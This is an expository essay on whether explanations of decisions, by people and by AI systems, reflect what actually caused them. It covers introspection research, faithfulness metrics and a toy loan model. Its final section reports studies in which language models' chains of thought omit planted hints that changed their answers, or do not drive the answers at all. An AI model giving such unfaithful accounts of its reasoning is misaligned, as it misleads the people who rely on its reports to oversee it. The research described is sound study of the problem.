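|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much they like her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants knew what had influenced their judgment of the woman's intelligence, but outsiders guessed it just as well (0.98). For the other judgments, participants and outsiders made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

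They explain the difference by saying that the culture specifies more clearly what should count towards intelligence. Lenders write down their criteria, so a single rule may both guide a loan officer's decision and supply her explanation. Her explanation would then be right more often than a shopper's, though someone who had read the rule book could have given the same explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge some of the weaknesses in their evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been responding to what the experiments seemed to demand. It also objects to the comparison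 with outsiders, because people who know their own minds will agree with outsiders who guess well. This could explain the result for intelligence, but not the result for liking, where the participants were wrong. Other critics reanalysed the job-application experiment with different statistical tests and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasoning. It is therefore safer to say that people often miss influences on their judgments than that they have no insight into them.

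### Reasons for a choice nobody had made

The stockings experiment can't show that any particular shopper was wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that can show this for individuals. The researchers showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

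Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they reported afterwards. When they missed a swap, they usually explained why they had chosen the face in front of them. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others seemed to describe their original choice. One participant praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those explanations and the rest.

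The dark hair can't have been the reason for choosing a blonde, so at least some of these explanations were false. That doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false too. Johansson and colleagues mention, only as a possibility, the radical reading that people normally make up their reasons. Their comparison does suggest that a listener couldn't tell a true explanation from an invented one by how confident or detailed it was.

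*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a similar experiment with jam and tea. People chose between two samples, and the experimenters secretly switched the contents before asking them to taste or smell their choice again and explain why they chose it. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

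Later experiments have replicated the effect, though its size varies. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that participants in a computerised version in Singapore noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports a detection rate of 40.5% over 264 altered answers. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents detected about 10% of changes at the time, but more than half when the researchers asked afterwards.

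That gap may exist because people notice and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by showing 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer and swapping eight of each person's choices. The participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, they picked out 84% of them from a sheet showing all the pairs, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened after swaps, including many they didn't report, which suggests surprise. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

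A second experiment, in which 23 people judged black-and-white faces, gave weaker results. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, compared with 83% in the first experiment. Grassi and colleagues say their results may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand, where people cannot blame a swap on a computer error. According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson thinks interviews with his participants confirmed the effect and ruled out the possibility that they were just afraid to speak up.

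If Grassi and colleagues are right, the swaps reveal less about self-knowledge than Johansson and colleagues thought. But they still show that people give reasons that did not produce their choices. Of the ten who never mentioned a swap, eight said they had knowingly justified pictures they had not chosen. The choices were also unimportant. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps. A loan officer might likewise notice if someone handed her the wrong file.

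### Reports made while thinking

Herbert Simon had an interest in defending verbal reports, since he and Newell had tested their programs against records of people thinking aloud. He and K. Anders Ericsson argued in 1980, and at greater length in 1984, that reports can be good data if people say what is passing through their minds while they do the task, without trying to explain it. If they report afterwards, they should do so immediately, before they forget. Nisbett and Wilson's participants instead had to name the causes of a judgment they had already made, and they could only infer any causes they had never attended to.

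Thinking aloud can record the steps a person attends to, and their order, while missing influences they never noticed. A pupil adding 36 and 59 might mutter "fifteen, carry one, nine, ninety-five". This is good evidence that she added in columns, because someone who rounded 59 up to 60 would have said "ninety-six" on the way. But it doesn't reveal how she knew that 6 and 9 make 15. Similarly, a shopper thinking aloud while choosing stockings might say that one pair felt softer, but not mention that its position on the right influenced her choice.

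The two sides disagree less than their reputations suggest. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people might report accurately if an experimenter alerted them in advance or interrupted them mid-process. Later tests of the method supported some caution about reports made after a task, because people forgot or made up a good deal in them. The researchers concluded that anyone who relies on such reports should check them by experiment, regardless of theory.

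So some human explanations are better for a machine to copy than others. Notes an officer makes as she works through a file come fairly close to meeting Ericsson and Simon's conditions, unlike a letter explaining the refusal a week later. Explanation A, which cites high debt and a short credit history, reads like such a letter.

### The double-standard argument

If people's reasons are unreliable, it may seem unfair to demand better ones from machines. The argument runs as follows:

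1. People accept an official's decision if the official gives good reasons for it.
2. Those reasons may not be what caused the decision.
3. An AI system that does an official's job should meet the same standard as the official.
4. Therefore, people should accept an AI system's decision if it comes with good reasons, even if those reasons did not cause it.

Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports on a 2017 talk in Sydney by Peter Norvig, then Google's research director. Norvig said that people decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that this explanation may not be the true one. He said machine learning might end up working the same way, with one system trained to give answers and another trained to explain them.

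Norvig did not conclude that such explanations are good enough. He imagined being refused a loan for lack of collateral, and said he could not tell from this explanation whether the real reason was the colour of his skin. He recommended looking at the decisions made in many cases. This check works well for the lender's formula, which refuses all four kinds of applicant with an old phone and approves all four kinds with a newer one. An inspector could discover this without seeing the formula, if the lender had recorded the phones and the inspector thought to compare them.

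This also casts doubt on the first premise. People don't accept officials' decisions on stated reasons alone. They can appeal, and they can compare how an official treats different people. If the officer says she refused someone a loan because of high debt but lends to everyone else with the same debt, few people will keep believing her.

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, given how opaque human decisions are. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli gives two reasons for holding machines to the same standard as people. First, machines that take over a human role should follow the norms for people in that role unless special considerations apply. Second, neural networks and human brains are opaque in the same way, since both work through so many interacting processes that no simpler description captures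 how they reach a decision. When a council bans tall buildings, it is enough to know the two or three considerations that influenced the majority, without knowing what happened in the councillors' brains.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied by defending a double standard. They argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and they discuss automated transport in particular. Lending also offers practical grounds for a stricter test. Loan officers differ, so an applicant whom one refuses may succeed with another, whereas a single formula makes the same mistake with everyone. Engineers can also inspect and rerun a model in ways that are impossible with a loan officer. Zerilli would reply that reading a large network's weights explains nothing to the applicant. That is true, but she can learn a good deal from rerunning the network with one feature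 changed.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes that people and machines are equally opaque. When people give reasons, they often adjust their later conduct to fit them. An officer who has told one applicant that high debt was the problem has some motive to treat debt the same way next time, because others may hold her to it, so her explanation may become truer after she gives it. The lender's formula does not change when the lender sends out A. This seems a real difference, though its importance depends on how consistently people act on the reasons they give.

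Even if all three premises were true, equal treatment would not require a low standard. If officers often fail to report the causes of their decisions, lenders could check the officers more carefully too. Zerilli's standard is also higher than the argument above suggests, because he thinks reasons must let people predict what the system will do.

### Causes and reasons

The argument depends on distinguishing two senses of "reason". A cause of a decision made it happen. A justifying reason counts in favour of the decision, whether or not anyone thought of it. If the officer refuses a man because he reminds her of her former husband, the resemblance caused her decision but doesn't justify it. If he also has debts he can't repay, they are a justifying reason to refuse him, even though they didn't affect her decision.

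Philosophers use the term "motivating reason" for a consideration that someone acts on because she thinks it counts in favour of acting. If the officer had refused the man because she thought his debts made him a bad risk, the debts would have been her motivating reason. By giving him that reason, she would have told him why she refused him and given him something to dispute.

Zerilli thinks that explanations of AI systems can give reasons in this way. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which is predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, we can predict a chess program's moves more easily by assuming that it wants to win than by following its code. Like McCarthy with his thermostat, Zerilli does not require the machine to have anything like a human mind, only that treating one of its states as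 a belief makes its behaviour easier to predict.

Zerilli's example is a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of its training pictures of wolves had snow in them. One can explain this in terms of belief: the network believed that snow indicates a wolf, saw snow, and concluded that the animal was a wolf. This is enough for a reader to reject the classification, since snow is not a property of wolves. Zerilli thinks an explanation is often sufficient for judging a decision if it is brief and lets people predict the system's behaviour much better than chance, even if it is incomplete or leaves out the network's internal steps.

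Kevin Baum and colleagues reached a similar view in 2022 by considering responsibility. They argue that a person who makes the final decision on an AI system's recommendation can be properly responsible for that decision only if she can understand why the system made the recommendation. If she disagrees with it, she can then weigh the system's reason against her own. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, similarly argues that explainable AI can supply public reasons that justify the outputs of opaque systems in science. Peters grants that people may remain uncertain about what caused an output, but points out that conclusions are also uncertain in science done entirely by humans.

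In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues that the view of Zerilli and of Baum and colleagues fails on both main accounts of what it is to act for a reason. On one account, reasons are mental states or dispositions that cause the action and include an attitude about what counts in its favour. The 3 in front of P causes refusals, but it is hard to see how a number in a sum could include the attitude that an old phone counts in favour of refusing anyone.

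On the other account, to give someone's reasons is to interpret the action so that it looks good from that person's point of view. Whoever gives the reasons must be able to answer further questions about why the person thought it right, which assumes that the person has recognisable beliefs and concerns. If an applicant asks an officer why old phones matter, the officer might say that people who can't afford a new one may struggle with repayments. If the applicant asks the same about the formula, someone could only explain how the 3 got there. Graff concludes that "causal explanations" is a more accurate term for what these methods provide, and that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much of a system and rely on it too heavily.

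Zerilli could reply that it does not matter whether the formula has attitudes, as long as ascribing them helps people predict what it will do. But the snow example is almost as useful if we say only that snow in the picture caused the network to answer "wolf", because a reader can reject the classification just as easily. Zerilli accepts that explanations that don't mention beliefs may work equally well if they are brief and predict accurately. So Graff can refuse to call these explanations reasons and still keep most of what Zerilli values in them.

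Prediction is also a limited test of explanation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between predicting a person's decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A language model could predict people's choices from one set of clues and attach a convincing story drawn from another, without explaining the choices. People could likewise predict a machine's behavior and give a plausible rationale for it that doesn't explain it.

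### Whether A can justify the refusal

A does badly on Zerilli's test. Read as a rule, it is the lender's model with the phone left out, and it matches the actual model for only four of the eight possible kinds of applicant, which is no better than chance. C (the old phone) matches it for all eight.

However, the result depends on who applies. If 95 of every 100 applicants had either all three features or none, A would predict at least 95 decisions correctly. Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which an explanation cites race although the model uses only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. He considers the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores, because it draws attention to a real pattern. A would be less valuable because it would draw attention away from the phone.

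Debt and a short credit history are still good reasons to refuse a loan. In that sense, A can justify the refusal even though A did not produce it. A judge who takes a bribe to convict a guilty man also reaches a verdict that the evidence supports. But nobody would say she decided well, and the evidence does not explain why she convicted him.

A also fails to justify how the lender treats people. Suppose the applicant's neighbour has the same high debt and short credit history but gets the loan because his phone is newer. If debt and credit history justified refusing her, they would justify refusing him too. The phone is the only difference between them, so the lender can't defend treating them differently without mentioning it.

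The lender could make A true by having an officer review the refusal. If she looked only at debt and credit history, and would have reversed the refusal if they had been good, then A would give her reasons for upholding it. An officer who approved every refusal and copied A into the letter would not make A true.

C identifies the cause, but the applicant still can't tell whether it is a good reason. Zerilli recognises this difficulty for patterns that existing knowledge can't explain. In one medical data set, patients with asthma were more likely to recover from pneumonia, which seems absurd until one learns that doctors treated them more aggressively. Similarly, old phones may predict default because of some third factor, or the pattern may hold only in this lender's records. The formula doesn't show which is true, but the people who chose to use it can have reasons for doing so, and the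 applicant can ask them what those are.

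## Faithfulness to the model as a standard

Answer A (high debt and a short credit history) gives good reasons for refusing a loan, but it fails the standard of faithfulness because the applicant would have got the loan with a newer phone. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Anyone can check this for the lender's formula by doing the sum, but researchers rely on indirect tests for a network with millions of weights because they can't check it directly.

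### Keeping human opinion out of the measurement

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is, because such ratings measure plausibility. Someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. For much the same reason, researchers can't pay annotators to write correct explanations to train an explanation method.

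They also object to tests based on the answers people consider correct. A model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes, but a human label records what the model should have done. If a classifier calls a husky a wolf because of the snow behind it, a test that rewards explanations for pointing to the animal will penalise the correct explanation, which points to the snow. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either, since an explanation can be useful without being true.

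They give the example of a judge who consults a model that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. If the judge believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind.

People can still take part in some tests under this argument. For example, someone can use an explanation to predict a model's output, then run the model to check the prediction. The argument also applies less to small models, since an engineer who can read D + H + 3P can see that A leaves out the phone.

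### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests depend on three assumptions, which they describe without necessarily endorsing.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same predictions. Researchers have used this to argue against the faithfulness of attention weights, by training a network to copy another's predictions while producing different attention weights.

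The loan model shows how the assumption can fail. Debt and credit history together add at most 2 points, so D + H + 3P reaches 3 exactly when P is 1. The lender could replace the formula with the rule "refuse if the phone is old" and make the same decision about all eight kinds of applicant. But the formula adds three numbers and the rule checks only one, so accurate descriptions of their steps would differ. A network trained to copy another may also work differently from it, and a faithful method should then explain the two differently. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different outputs for the same input on different runs, so a single run is weak evidence that two models agree.

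The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers who accept it can change an input slightly, for instance by adding a constant to every value, and check whether the explanation stays the same when the output does.

A lender might look at credit history for applicants under 25 and at debt for everyone else. It could refuse two similar applicants, aged 24 and 25, who both have high debt and a short credit history, but for different reasons, so a faithful method should explain the two refusals differently. With language models, it is also hard to say which inputs are similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change the output, even though a person would read the two texts the same way.

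The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. Feature attribution relies on it, because a single number for each feature can't represent an effect that two features have only in combination. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example from credit scoring. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the applicant's file.

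A well-known attribution method, based on Shapley values from game theory, splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use. A letter that lists only two reasons would therefore list the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either of the unlisted factors would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones would. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

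Changing one feature at a time can fail to show which features matter. When two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter.

### Removal tests on the loan model

If an explanation names the features that mattered, then removing them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. For the applicant with all three features, setting a feature to 0 removes it:

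- Set D and H to 0. The score is 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 and the refusal stands, so A fails.
- Set P to 0. The score is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and she gets the loan, so C (the old phone) passes.
- Keep only P. The score is 3 and the lender still refuses her, so the phone is enough by itself.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turn these steps into two measures for models that classify text. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to its original answer:

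comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without the named features)

sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(named features alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model loses confidence when the named features are removed. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because it measures how much confidence the model loses when only the named features are kept. The lender's formula does not give probabilities, so the table uses 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

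| Explanation | Features it names | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D, H | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B | D, H, P | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| C | P | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

A does as badly as possible on both measures. B does as well as C, although two of the features it named made no difference to the decision. An explanation that names every feature will usually do well, so a fair comparison has to limit how many each method may name. DeYoung and colleagues suggest using the average number of words that human annotators marked, so human labels are still used, but only to set the length. For their main results, they average scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words instead of choosing one limit.

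The result also depends on which output the researcher measures. Removing debt and credit history lowers the applicant's score from 5 to 3, and removing the phone lowers it from 5 to 2. Measured in points, A is two-thirds as comprehensive as C. Debt and credit history did raise her score, but they did not affect the decision, which is what she asked about.

DeYoung and colleagues tested the measures on seven collections of text. On film reviews, removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for attention weights and 0.06 for words ranked at random. But attention weights matched the words people had marked better than LIME did. LIME also had the highest comprehensiveness score on five of the other six collections, though on some of them every method scored close to zero.

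### Substitute models and predictions

Some explanations, such as decision trees and lists of rules, can make decisions themselves. Researchers can run such an explanation and the model on the same cases and count how often they agree, a measure called fidelity. B and C both agree with the lender's model on all eight kinds of applicant when treated as rules, so fidelity can't show whether the lender adds three numbers or looks only at the phone.

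Other explanations need a reader to work out what they imply. In one test, people see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and predict the model's output. Their accuracy measures simulatability.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the reader. It studies agentic explanation systems, in which a language model chooses explanation tools, applies them to another model and describes the results. The models to be explained are three programs that play Crafter, an open-world game. The researchers rewarded one for seeking diamonds and another for hoarding items, and penalised the third for attacking monsters. In one situation, two of the programs choose the same action but follow different rules, so a sensible explanation based on general knowledge of the game may be true of one and false of the other.

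The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each consisting of a program, a game situation and a question, such as why the program makes a pickaxe instead of a sword. A language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions of what the program would do if the situation were changed in ways the model chooses. The researchers make those changes, run the program and count how many predictions come true.

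Kim and colleagues also built a system that checks its own explanations. It drafts an explanation, divides it into separate claims, and tests the doubtful ones by running the program on edited situations. It then removes or rewrites any claim that the results contradict. Its explanations led to correct predictions 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best alternative, which displayed the output of several tools. A version that reconsidered its draft without testing it reached 18%. All the systems that used a language model scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency, so fluency did not show which explanations were accurate.

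These figures have several limitations. The predictions depend on the explanation, so the tests may be easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims than for one that describes a broad strategy. The new system also has an advantage because it checks its claims in much the same way as the benchmark scores them. Kim and colleagues did not compare it with a system that ran the program equally often without targeting particular claims, and no human readers took part.

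An explanation can also seem to help readers make predictions that they would have made without it. On three well-known datasets on diabetes, credit and reoffending, explanations by a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the system that tests its claims and 0.5 for guessing. The language model could presumably rely on general knowledge, such as the link between glucose and diabetes. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important feature, the score of the model without access fell, while the claim-testing system's score stayed about the same. Correct predictions are therefore good evidence of faithfulness only when readers could not have made them from general knowledge.

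### Intervening inside the model

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing something inside the model. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, its answer changed. This supports the explanation that the model used the state to work out the capital.

This kind of intervention can distinguish the lender's formula from the rule about phones, which no test on applications can do. Suppose an engineer runs the formula for an applicant with a new phone, stops it after it adds D and H, and changes that subtotal to 3. The final score is 3 + 0 = 3, and the lender refuses. The phone rule has no subtotal to change. However, a real application can never produce a subtotal above 2, so the experiment shows how the program works without showing how it treats any actual applicant.

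It is much less clear what to change in a neural network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that interventions on internal states usually depend on assumptions about which states are relevant. It adds that an explanation may match selected internal signals but still leave out part of the computation.

### Whether strict faithfulness is possible

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ from what the model does on some inputs. Researchers who look hard enough will therefore find counterexamples to any method. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that nobody will probably ever find, and they think it unproductive to keep showing that each method falls short.

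Losing information does not always lead to error, though. C leaves out debt and credit history and still predicts all eight decisions, because those features never change the outcome. A short summary of a large network will probably leave out something that does affect the output.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful for some inputs and not for others. If we read A as the rule "refuse if the applicant has both high debt and a short credit history", it gives the right decision for three of the four kinds of applicant with a new phone, but only one of the four with an old phone. Someone who knew this could rely on A more for applicants with new phones.

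But A correctly predicts the decision for only one applicant with an old phone, the woman who asked why the lender had refused her, and it gives the wrong cause for her refusal. A measure of faithfulness should therefore include removal tests as well as agreement with the model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the exact measure for others to develop, and someone still has to decide which errors are acceptable before calling a method "sufficiently faithful".

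Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree also helps answer the objection that a complete account would be unreadable. C is far from a complete description of the model, but it is true that the phone made the difference. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for non-experts to understand. They suggest using language models to rephrase these explanations in plain words, but warn that the rephrased version may omit things or include made-up causes, so they recommend verifying it. The claim-testing system for Crafter includes a verification step, which makes it process about 2.6 times as much text per question as a version without one.

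### When the tests disagree

Different tests can favour different explanations of the same output. Shanklin and colleagues show this with an invented model that has four features and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three feature attributions, each of which assigns a number to every feature. Two of the tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are measured here in points and use only the two features with the highest numbers. A third test, infidelity, averages the squared differences between the four numbers and the actual drops in the score.

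| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution does best on each test. The first attribution gives the exact effect of removing each feature, but its top two features alone produce a score of only 1, because most of the first feature's effect comes from its combination with the third and fourth.

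Measures of faithfulness also disagree on real models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a study in which several popular measures were only weakly correlated, and the method that ranked best on one often ranked worst on another. The paper recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that this shows the general requirement of faithfulness is incomplete, rather than that faithfulness is several properties or that most of the tests measure it badly. Someone who says that two features explain an output may mean that the output depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they would have been enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. An explanation can have a definite degree of faithfulness once people have settled which claim it makes.

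How an explanation will be used can help settle this. American lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official guidance requires these to be factors the lender actually considered or scored. Explanation A meets that requirement, because debt and credit history both added points. But the guidance also forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, so A would fail for omitting the phone.

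A removal test also needs replacements for the values it removes, and the right choice can again depend on the purpose. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, which compares a refused applicant with an approved one. The bank's researchers illustrate it with a profile that is better than 75% of applicants on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues think a profile just above the pass mark would be more suitable, because the applicant should learn from the letter where she fell short of approval. They find no equally clear answer to how the letter should treat factors that matter only in combination. The purpose therefore narrows the choice of test but may leave more than one reasonable option.

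### Inputs the model has never seen

If someone deletes the important words from a film review, the result may be unlike any text the model learned from. If the model's confidence then falls, the words in the explanation may have mattered to its prediction, or the review may just no longer make sense. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model given unnatural text may do something unrelated to the test, such as refuse to answer.

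They also report that language models may still predict a text's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it, apparently by relying on what the models learned in training. They conclude that such tests are unsuitable for language models, but acknowledge that if the prediction stays the same without the words an explanation names, this is a reason to doubt the explanation. The test is harder to interpret when the prediction changes.

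This problem doesn't arise for the loan model, because every combination of 0s and 1s describes a possible applicant. It could arise, however, if the lender had trained the model on records in which everyone with an old phone also had high debt. Setting D to 0 and leaving P at 1 would then describe a kind of applicant that isn't in the data, and the model's score for that applicant might show little about how it scores real ones.

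Researchers can reduce the problem by replacing features with realistic values instead of blanks, or by retraining the model on data without those features. Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar, but it also produces a different model, which may have learned to use other features instead. Deleting randomly chosen words for comparison, as with the film reviews, at least gives some idea of how much damage deletion does by itself.

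### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2018 for designing models that people can interpret from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the case for such models is that their explanations should be more faithful. If the model is a short formula or a list of rules, the explanation can be the model itself, so nothing is lost in a summary and nobody has to alter the inputs to infer how the model works. For the lender, this means sending out B, or preferably a plain-language version of it.

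Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a readable design guarantees a faithful explanation, and want models with such designs to undergo the same tests as any other. DeYoung and colleagues were less cautious about text classifiers that receive only the words chosen by a selector. They called these models inherently faithful and tested only whether the chosen words agreed with those people had marked, although the positions of the chosen words can also carry information about the verdict.

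Even B would need checking. Suppose the lender's software sets P to 1 whenever information about the phone is missing. The formula would be correct, but an applicant with a new phone might get a letter citing an old phone as the reason for the decision. An inspector could find this error by submitting test applications, but not by reading the formula alone.

Rudin's recommendation is strongest when a developer can still choose the model and a readable one performs well enough. It is less useful to someone who has to explain a large network already in use.

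### What a model's reasoning process is

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of a model's reasoning process, but they also ask what such a process is and how anyone could compare two of them. If reasoning means weighing considerations for and against a decision, as a loan officer does, then the lender's formula doesn't reason, and no explanation of it could be faithful. Their definition would then apply only to systems that weigh considerations as people do, although McCarthy's definition of AI allows machines to use any method.

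On a causal reading, which avoids this restriction, an explanation is faithful if its claims about what caused the output are true. C is faithful because the applicant would have got the loan if the phone had been newer and everything else had stayed the same. Judging this doesn't require deciding whether the formula has reasons. The small network that adds numbers by rotation can also have a faithful explanation, although no person adds that way.

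These causes may be features of the input or steps inside the model. If only the effects of inputs matter, the lender's formula and the rule about phones have the same faithful explanations, because they respond identically to every application. If the internal steps matter too, B is faithful to the formula but not to the rule. Shanklin and colleagues recognise that people could disagree about which kind of fact an explanation must match, and they limit their analysis to tests that compare a model's outputs for different inputs. The effects of inputs are enough for someone who wants to know whether a newer phone would have helped, but an engineer who wants to repair the formula needs to know the steps.

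Under the causal reading, readers still help decide what an explanation means. "The application came from an old phone" could mean that the phone was necessary for the refusal, enough for it, or one influence among several. Readers can settle this without their opinions entering the measurement. Researchers can ask applicants what they understand by C, and if most think a newer phone would have got them the loan, researchers can test that claim by setting P to 0.

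## Language models' written accounts of their reasoning

A language model learns to write from human writing, so its account of its own reasoning will usually read like a person's account, whether or not it is true. This makes language models the hardest case for anyone who judges explanations by human-likeness. Suppose a lender replaces its formula with a language model, and half of the model's accounts of its refusals are true. If 98% of the true accounts and 97% of the false ones sound like a loan officer, an applicant who receives one that sounds like a loan officer should raise her confidence in it from 50% to only

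(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.97), or about 50.3%.

Developers also train models to sound more human. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by rewarding correct answers, and the text the model wrote before answering mixed English with Chinese. For the released version, R1, DeepSeek added training on readable English examples. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) report that the added training made the answers less accurate and brought no measured improvement in the validity of the text before them.

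### Chains of thought and self-explanations

A model writes its chain of thought before the answer, so the text can help produce the answer. A self-explanation written afterwards can't have affected it. If the lender's language model writes "high debt, short credit history" and then refuses the loan, an engineer can change those words and see whether the decision changes. This test wouldn't work if the model wrote the same words a week later in reply to the applicant, because it would already have refused the loan.

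The two kinds of text therefore need different tests. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) calls an account causally faithful if the model's answer depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it reflects how the model decided. A chain of thought can be causally faithful without being explanatorily faithful. For example, the answer may depend on every line of a calculation that the model only did because of something it never mentioned.

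A model's answer may not depend on its chain of thought. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short Claude models' chains of thought and inserted mistakes into them, and found that how much the answers depended on the text varied considerably from task to task. When the answer doesn't depend on the text, the chain of thought is a self-explanation written before the answer instead of after it.

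Most users don't see a model's full chain of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold it from users of their main products, and that OpenAI shows a summary instead. Even if the chain of thought is faithful, the summary may leave out the part that mattered to the answer.

### Testing with planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model's written account of its reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C. They then repeat the question with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model now answers B, they check whether its account mentions the professor.

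In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method in several versions, one of which gave models worked examples where the correct option was always (A). This pattern influenced the models' answers to new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate a more complete account.

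Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. According to the main judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

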